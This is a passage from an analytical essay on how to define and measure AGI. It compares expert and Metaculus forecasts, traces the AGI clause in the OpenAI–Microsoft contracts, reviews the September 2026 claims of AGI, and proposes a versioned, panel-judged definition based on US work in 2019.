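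A fixed baseline can also be each respondent's own current work, as in *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026). Over half of the staff at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, thought that by 2030 AI could handle four fifths or more of what they do now. Only 5% of American workers thought the same about their own jobs. Since the two groups do different work, the figures don't show how far they disagree about AI. A programmer and a roofer with the same view of AI could give very different answers.

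Forecasts from models need the same care. Davidson's 2023 model gave a median date of 2043 for AGI, which he takes to cover all cognitive tasks. He compares this with the 2053 date from Bio Anchors, an earlier Open Philanthropy framework that estimates the computing power needed for advanced AI partly from biology. Both dates use the same assumptions about how much computing power training would take. The ten-year difference comes from changes to the model, including larger spending on training and AI's own contribution to research. But Bio Anchors explicitly forecast transformative AI, so the comparison works only if its date also holds for AGI.

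### Questions that rest on a named test or prize

Forecasting platforms try to avoid vague definitions by listing checkable criteria. The best-known AGI question on Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, concerns when someone will devise, test and publicly announce the first general AI system. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) records that the median forecast moved from 2055 in January 2022 to 2033 in June 2025.

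The criteria include a two-hour Turing test with judges who try to expose the machine, assembling a scale model of a Ferrari from instructions, and minimum scores on two named benchmarks. These are easier to check than "most economically valuable work", but they don't represent paid work. They have no task weights or baseline economy, so a forecast of 2033 can't be converted into a date for any value of A(t, b).

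Metaculus also has a question about "weakly general" AI, whose criteria show how specific tests can become outdated. One criterion requires a machine to pass the kind of Turing test that would win the silver award of the Loebner Prize, a contest for chatbots. Nobody has held the contest since 2019, so whoever resolves the question has to imagine what its judges would have decided. Another requires a system to score well on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American university entrance test, with fewer than ten SAT papers in its training data. This limit made sense when engineers built a separate program for each test. Today's leading models are trained on much of the web, almost certainly including more than ten SAT papers, so a model could answer every question correctly and still fail.

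The same question requires the system to learn an old video game, *Montezuma's Revenge*, within 100 hours of play. If a condition like this is the last one left, the forecast becomes partly a guess about when somebody will bother to run the test. People chose such tests because they expected a machine that passed all of them to have broad abilities. If machines can pass them without those abilities, which may happen, the same wording no longer measures what the question's author wanted to know.

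The change from 2055 to 2033 is still meaningful. Sarma and colleagues note that forecasts for both the weak and the strong question have moved from about fifty years away to about five. The criteria barely changed over that time, so most of the movement reflects changed expectations of how machines will perform on those tests.

### How to compare two forecasts

The following procedure keeps changes in meaning separate from changes in belief.

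1. **Record what each forecast is about.** Copy the exact wording and note the baseline year, the task list, the weights, the threshold, the comparator and the feasibility condition, including any limit on cost. Where the wording leaves something out, write "not stated" instead of guessing. Also note who answered, when, and how the analysts combined the answers.
2. **Convert the numbers where a conversion exists.** Use the same probability for both forecasts, remove conditions such as "if it happens before 2100", and combine the answers in the same way.
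3. **Look for a question that stayed the same.** If the same people answered identical wording twice, the change in their answers estimates the change in belief. A second sample from the same population is the next best thing.
4. **Compare the difficulty of the definitions.** Even if nobody can say how many years separate 90% of tasks from 100%, a consistent forecaster can't expect 100% first. This sometimes shows that a disagreement must be about the pace of AI, as with the AI Futures Project's update.
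5. **Report anything left over as incomparable.** Giving two dates with their definitions is better than subtracting one from the other.

The 2016 and 2019 surveys make a good test. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues changed the definition for their new sample, but they also resurveyed people who had answered in 2016 and showed them the old definition.

| | AI Impacts, 2016 | Zhang and colleagues, 2019 |
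|---|---|---|
| Baseline year | Not stated | 2019 |
| Task list | "Every task" | Tasks in O\*NET |
| Weights | Not needed at 100% | Not stated |
| Threshold | 100% | Over 90% |
| Comparator | Human workers | Median person paid to do the task |
| Feasibility condition | Unaided, and cheaper than people | Machines working collectively, no cost limit |
| Even odds by | 2058 | 2060 |

The first column gives 2058 rather than AI Impacts' own figure of 2061 because Zhang and colleagues reanalysed the 2016 answers with the method they used for their own data. This three-year difference comes entirely from the statistical method, and it is larger than the two-year change from 2058 to 2060 that needs explaining.

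They could match 49 people's answers from both years. On the old wording, this group's date for even odds moved from 2062 to 2076, or 14 years later. If everyone surveyed in 2016 had changed their minds by the same amount, they would have given 2058 + 14 = 2072 in 2019. The new sample gave 2060 on the new wording, 12 years earlier. The split is therefore:

- changed belief: 2076 − 2062 = +14 years
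- changed meaning: 2060 − 2072 = −12 years
- total: +14 − 12 = +2 years

The direction makes sense because the new definition is easier in several respects. Machines may fail nearly a tenth of the tasks and may cost more than people. On this reading, researchers had become much more cautious, but the easier definition hid the change.

But 49 people are too few to rely on, and their 14-year shift isn't statistically significant. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) used the old wording with a much larger sample, and its date was 2060, compared with 2061 in 2016. If beliefs hardly changed over those six years, the change by 2019 was probably close to zero, and the easier definition made almost no difference. That is plausible, because respondents seem to pay little attention to the word "every". The larger samples deserve more weight, although beliefs could have moved one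 way by 2019 and back by 2022. The evidence is consistent with anything from no change in belief to a delay of 14 years, so the dates 2058 and 2060 don't prove that expert opinion was stable. The 2022 survey also warns that the altered definition makes much of the 2019 data not directly comparable with its own.

The change between 2022 and 2023 is much clearer. The forecast date for every task moved from 2060 to 2047, although the question's wording was identical. The 2023 sample included new venues, but Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the two original venues held very similar views to the rest. Nearly all of the 13-year shift must therefore come from changed beliefs, probably because ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared between the two surveys.

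Some estimates can't be compared because there is no way to convert one into the other. In 2018, the median respondent to Gruetzemacher and colleagues' survey thought AI could already do 21.5% of the tasks people were paid for. In 2023, Davidson put the share of cognitive tasks that AI could readily automate at under 1%. The first figure is a guess based on a count of all paid tasks, while Davidson inferred the second from the AI market and weighted tasks by value. The difference between the two is therefore not evidence that AI became more or less capable.

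## Deciding that the threshold has been met, and revising the definition

A test produces a score with a margin of error, so somebody still has to decide whether the model has met the threshold. Suppose a model passes tasks worth an estimated 55% of the baseline year's wages, with a range of 47% to 63%. A developer whose obligations end when AGI arrives will want to declare success, and a partner who loses money when it does will ask for another test. To prevent this dispute, the definition has to name who decides and set a date after which new evidence must wait for the next decision.

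The definition also needs a rule for doubtful cases, and the right rule depends on what follows from the verdict. If a contract transfers valuable rights when AGI arrives, the whole range should have to lie above the threshold, so that nobody gains from an unclear result. A precaution should start sooner, when the upper end of the range passes one half, because waiting for certainty could defeat its purpose. OpenAI's promise to assist a rival that is close to AGI is one such precaution. People will want to change the definition as work changes, so it also needs a rule on who may revise it and which verdicts a revision affects.

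### The OpenAI–Microsoft clause

From 2019 to 2026, the contracts between OpenAI and Microsoft made valuable rights depend on whether AGI had arrived. In 2019, Microsoft invested $1 billion and provided computing infrastructure in exchange for access to OpenAI's technology (The Daily Star, *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*). *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) starts from the phrase "pre-AGI technologies", which OpenAI used in its July 2019 announcement to describe what it would license. The contract became public in the court case between Elon Musk and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*, it defined AGI in almost the same words as OpenAI's Charter, without a baseline year.

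VentureBeat quotes OpenAI's description of its structure at the time, under which the six members of its nonprofit board would determine when the company had attained AGI. Microsoft's licences would not cover a system the board judged to be AGI. Fortune (2025) reports that this arrangement caused tension because Microsoft worried that OpenAI might declare AGI prematurely.

In December 2024, the news site The Information reported a second definition, from a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft. OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion in total. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this as an addition to the test based on work. The addition helped protect investors, since Microsoft would keep its rights until it could expect its full return. But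 it is a poor measure of ability, because profits also depend on competition and prices. The wording was also open to dispute, since a system may be *able* to generate $100 billion long before it has done so.

The companies changed the procedure in October 2025. In *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*, OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft's rights to models and products would now last until 2032 and include models developed after AGI. Three things still depended on the verdict:

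- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and its cloud service's exclusive right to offer access to the models, would last until AGI.
- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first.

The panel stopped OpenAI from ending these arrangements by its declaration alone. But the announcement gave the panel no power to act until OpenAI made a declaration, and OpenAI stood to gain from making one. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* points out that the companies hadn't disclosed who would sit on the panel, what criteria it would use or what AGI meant. The rule for research methods was the most practical of these arrangements because its 2030 date applied even if the experts never agreed.

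In a joint statement with Microsoft in February 2026, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for judging it remained the same. The companies then amended the agreement again. OpenAI (2026) set out the new terms on 27 April in *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership*, which doesn't mention AGI. Microsoft's licence still runs to 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI's payments continue to 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison inferred from that phrase that the AGI clause had been removed, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reports its removal.

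| Period | What counted as AGI | Who decided | What depended on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | Outperforming humans at most economically valuable work | OpenAI | Whether Microsoft's licences covered a system |
| From 2023 (reported) | The same, plus the ability to generate about $100 billion | OpenAI | The same licences |
| From October 2025 | Not disclosed | An expert panel, once OpenAI had declared AGI | Exclusivity, revenue sharing and research rights |
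| From April 2026 | No definition | Nobody | Nothing |

The Decoder attributes the final renegotiation to OpenAI's plan to sell through Amazon's cloud service, so the vague definition may not have been the reason for dropping the clause. Still, the two companies had ample legal resources and a direct interest in a workable test, and they ended up using calendar dates instead. *Our structure*, OpenAI's current description of its governance, still gives the mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, but it contains no rule about who decides that AGI has arrived.

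### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At the press briefing, its president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" but said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that no contract depended on the term any more and described it as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026) quotes the exchange in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* and concludes that AGI has become a marketing term. Before April, a formal declaration would have gone to the expert panel, but by September Brockman could make one without legal consequences.

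Three days later, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, posted that "AGI has arrived". In the post, which The Tribune's *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI* reproduces, he credited more than 100,000 Nvidia processors with training the model and added that another 400,000 were about to come online. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* reports that this was his second such declaration of the year, and TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that ‘AGI has arrived’* reports that he had recently called the term effectively meaningless. Huang may be right, but his interest in selling processors is a good reason to want someone else to decide whether the threshold has been met.

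The AGI Society, an association of AGI researchers, noted that neither man had given a definition, a test or a threshold. It therefore compared Astra's published results with tests that researchers have proposed, including Turing's imitation game, Steve Wozniak's coffee test and Nilsson's employment test. For the imitation game, it had to rely on evidence from earlier GPT models. The society concluded that the field has no generally accepted empirical test for AGI.

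Nilsson's test is the one that concerns paid work. Astra's results include mathematics, software, web browsing and unfamiliar puzzle games, but no examination for any of the 22 jobs in his sample. Some of those jobs can be ruled out without an examination, because Astra is software without a body and can't wash dishes or carry shingles up a ladder for a roofer. Astra therefore fails if passing means doing all the jobs. The test could instead be scored by the fraction of jobs a system can do, but nobody has measured that fraction for Astra.

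The society also raised the question of which systems' abilities count, which a definition ought to answer. Days after the launch, OpenAI published a proof concerning the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. An internal model more capable than Astra had found it, and Astra then formalized and checked it. A claim about Astra can't rest on what the other model did. A measure of all the machines of 2026 could include both, but a judge can test an unreleased model only if its developer allows it.

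Critics of the claims had trouble with definitions as well. The psychologist Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered no evidence or definitions. Marcus pointed to a list of ten varied tasks that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had drawn up. A machine would have to complete at least eight of them. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* objects that Marcus had also helped write a different definition, with Hendrycks and colleagues, and that several of the ten tasks look more like superintelligence. Either standard might be reasonable, but a reader who can choose between them after seeing the results can decide whether the machine passes. ARC Prize, which runs the puzzle-game test that Astra nearly completed, was more careful. According to the Australian Computer Society (ACS), the group saw meaningful progress but did not claim that Astra was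 AGI.

### Whether a definition stays the same over time

Aguilera Briones's framework of June 2026 addresses this problem by evaluating existing definitions of AGI rather than offering a new one. It scores each definition as low, partial or high on five criteria: whether competent people could agree on a test's result, whether the definition requires breadth, whether it is explicit about autonomy, whether it specifies the standard of comparison, and whether it has "procedural stability". A separate, unscored audit records who wrote the definition, who benefits from the verdict, who certifies it, whether outsiders can check or appeal, and who may change the rules.

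Procedural stability means that the same rule gives comparable results at different times. It requires that the threshold be set before anyone knows the results, that every change be recorded, that results under earlier versions still make sense after a revision, and that revisions apply only to later results. One of OpenAI's goals would fail the first requirement. The Decoder reports that Altman and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, want to develop a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 and plan to "define what that means" when the time comes.

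The Charter's definition gets "partial" for procedural stability, as it does on the other four criteria. There is no versioned record of how anyone would reinterpret the occupational baseline as work changes. In the definition's favour, Aguilera Briones observes that the labour it uses as a benchmark changes slowly, which is fair over a year or two. But at the rate implied by Autor and colleagues' estimate of new work, about 9% of American employment in 2026 would be in kinds of work that had appeared since the Charter was published in 2018. That share could easily decide a close case.

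A stricter scorer might have given the Charter "low", because a judge who chooses between its fixed and moving readings after testing the machine is in effect setting the threshold afterwards. The scores are one informed reader's opinion, since Aguilera Briones selected the definitions, wrote the scoring rules and did all the scoring alone. Aguilera Briones acknowledges that other people still have to apply the framework independently.

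The criterion also does little to separate the definitions, since four of the five that Aguilera Briones scored received "partial" for it. One was the approach behind ARC Prize's tests, which measures how efficiently a system learns new skills. The organisers openly replaced the first version of their test with a harder one, giving it a version number and explaining the change. But scores on the two versions can't be compared directly. Good records alone don't solve that problem, and a definition of AGI would face it every time its baseline changed.

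### Rules for revising a definition

Statistical agencies revise their measures regularly and have to keep the old figures usable. Four of their habits suit a definition of AGI.

The simplest way to keep track of revisions is to number the versions. For example, a reader who knows that O\*NET changed its rule for keeping tasks in release 29.0 won't assume that machines took over the tasks dropped from the list. A definition could use whole numbers for changes that might alter a verdict, such as a new baseline year, and decimals for corrections, such as a misprinted wage. Every verdict should carry the version number, so that people write "met under version 1.0" rather than just "met".

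Changes to the definition should apply only to later decisions. Suppose version 1 uses the work of 2019 as its baseline, and a panel decides in 2030 that machines can do 62% of it. In 2031 the panel adopts version 2, which uses the work of 2029, and machines can do only 44% of that. If version 2 applied retroactively, it would reverse the finding that AGI had arrived in 2030, and anyone who had given up rights in the meantime would go to court. Under a forward-only rule, the 2030 decision stands. The panel should also announce a change at least a year before it takes effect, so that it can't adjust the threshold for a system it has already seen.

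An overlap period lets readers compare scores from before and after a revision. For two or three years, the panel reports each result under both the old and new definitions. Suppose the scores in 2031 are 64% under the old definition and 44% under the new one, and in 2032 they are 68% and 50%. The 20-point difference in 2031 comes entirely from the change of definition, because the machines are the same. The rise from 44% to 50% comes from better machines. Without the overlap, a reader would see 62% in 2030 and 44% in 2031 and might think that AI had got worse.

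The last habit is to schedule the next revision in advance, as the United States does when it replaces its occupational classification. For a definition of AGI, this means setting an expiry date, because old work becomes harder to test every year and a definition that nobody can test shouldn't trigger legal duties. Researchers can keep calculating A(t, 2019) after the definition expires. A contract that uses the definition also has to specify what happens if it expires before the threshold is met, as the agreement of October 2025 did for research methods by setting a date of 2030.

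### Karnofsky's 2016 clause in December 2026

In 2016 Karnofsky estimated at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. Half of that period has now passed. The clause about human work has five parts to check.

| Part of the clause | Verdict, December 2026 | What would change or settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The majority of full-time jobs | Not met | Machines that can farm, build, clean and care |
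| Over 50% of wages | Undetermined, probably not met | Tests that represent more than half of 2016 wages |
| Unaided | Met for some computer tasks only | Work that nobody has to check |
| At a cost in the same range as people | Met for much office work in rich countries, undetermined elsewhere | A stated limit, such as twice local pay |
| Worldwide | Undetermined | Tasks collected in poor countries as well as rich ones |

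The verdict on jobs doesn't need precise figures. Suppose, generously, that 30% of the world's full-time jobs in 2016 were office jobs, that machines can do every task in them, and that they can do a tenth of the tasks in all other jobs. The automatable share is then

(0.30 × 1) + (0.70 × 0.10) = 37%

The machines' share would pass one half only if office jobs made up more than 44% of the total. Some smallholders don't have full-time jobs in the usual sense, and leaving them out would raise the machines' share. But even if farms had a quarter of all jobs and all of those were left out, the office share would rise only to 40% and the machines' share to 46%.

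The wage condition is harder to judge because office work is better paid and so counts for more. If tasks done at a computer earned 60% of the world's wages in 2016, machines would have to do 83% of that work (0.5 ÷ 0.6) to meet the condition without doing any physical work. If those tasks earned 80%, the requirement would fall to 63%. Nobody has measured the worldwide share, and GDPval covers too little of the world's paid work to narrow it down. The Remote Labor Index and Epoch's trials suggest that machines still fall short. The wage condition deserves the most attention because Karnofsky wrote "and/or", which means that meeting it alone would be enough.

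"Unaided" work on a computer is no longer a distant prospect. OpenAI describes Astra as able to enter customer data, test websites and install software by itself. The Tribune reports that it completed 72.6% of the tasks in a test of computer use, at about 40 minutes each. How much the failures matter depends on the work. If a failed installation produces an error message, the system can try again without help. But if it types the wrong figures into a customer's record, somebody has to check every record to find the errors, so a person is still doing part of the job.

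Listed prices are a reasonable starting point for comparing costs. Astra costs $10 per million tokens (short pieces of text) that it reads and $50 per million that it writes, so a long office task in which it read two million tokens and wrote 100,000 would cost $25. If a person took seven hours to do the same task, their work would cost about $210 at a salary of $60,000 a year, or about $7 at $2,000 a year. Astra would be far cheaper than the first worker but more than three times as expensive as the second. Karnofsky's phrase "same range" leaves it unclear whether three times is close enough.

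Unusual tasks can cost much more. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the cheapest successful run of its puzzle games, which scored 98.6%, cost $17,332. ARC Prize paid its human players about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses, so the same money would have paid for about 1,350 human attempts. Unless the run included that many games, the model cost more per game than a person. Puzzle games aren't a job, but the comparison suggests that the price list alone isn't enough to judge cost.

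"Worldwide" mainly affects the other parts of the definition. It makes the jobs condition harder to meet, because a larger share of people outside rich countries do physical work, and it makes the wage condition harder to test. Evidence that a machine prepares American tax returns well doesn't establish that it can keep the books of a shop in Malawi, where some records may be on paper and customers may buy on credit.

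The clause about human work isn't met on jobs, and nobody has shown that it is met on wages. A judge who requires proof should therefore rule that machines haven't met it. A judge would have to assess the other two conditions in Karnofsky's definition separately.

### A model definition

The definition below specifies every choice. It uses the work of 2019, the last year before the pandemic distorted wages and before language models became ordinary office tools. It covers only the United States, because no comparable list of tasks exists for the world. The threshold is one half, to match the word "most" in the Charter and in Nilsson's abstract. Someone who wants AGI to mean the ability to do nearly all human work could raise the threshold to 95% and leave the rest unchanged.

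The test would be expensive to apply because it needs 2,000 tasks, about 50% more than GDPval, and many of them are physical. A random sample of that size has a margin of error of about 2 percentage points either way. The hours for each task would be the weakest part of the data because they would have to come from people's memories of 2019. The National Academy of Sciences, the suggested body for appointing the panel, would have to agree to do so.

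**Artificial general intelligence, version 1.0.** *A system is AGI if it can do, unaided, tasks that earned more than half of all pay from work in the United States in 2019.*

- **Tasks.** The list is the last O\*NET release of 2019, including physical tasks. A task keeps the purpose it had in 2019, but the system may use any method. Work that first appeared after 2019 doesn't count.
- **Weights.** Each task counts by the hours people spent on it in 2019 multiplied by their hourly pay. Pay comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, with household surveys for the self-employed, farm workers and domestic staff. At least 20 people who held each occupation in 2019 estimate the hours.
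- **The system.** One system must take on tasks drawn at random, without engineers building a new machine for any of them. Employers may spend up to a year preparing for it, if the cost would pay for itself within three years at an employer of median size. Laws that reserve a task for humans don't count against the system.
- **The human worker.** The standard is the median worker in the occupation in 2019, with the tools that were ordinary for the job that year.
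- **Cost and time.** An acceptable result, including failed attempts and checking, may cost no more than it cost to employ the worker in 2019, adjusted for inflation. The system must finish in the time the job allowed.
- **The test.** The panel draws 2,000 new tasks each year, with each task's chance of selection in proportion to its weight. Three experienced people from the occupation see the result without knowing who produced it, next to samples of work from 2019. The system passes the task if at least two of them judge the result as good as the median worker's. Tasks that nobody can test count as failures.
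- **The decider.** The National Academy of Sciences appoints a panel of seven. Nobody may serve who has worked for an AI developer, or owned shares in one, in the past five years. A verdict needs five votes, and the panel publishes its reasons.
- **The date.** The panel decides every 1 December on systems that it could test by 1 June.
- **Doubtful cases.** The verdict is "met" if the whole 95% confidence interval lies above one half and "not met" if the whole interval lies below. Otherwise it is "undetermined", which triggers no rights or duties, and the developer may submit the system again the following year.
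- **Revision.** Only the panel may revise the definition, with a year's notice. Changes get a new version number and apply only to later decisions, and the panel reports results under both versions for two years. Version 1.0 expires on 31 December 2036, and verdicts reached under it remain valid.
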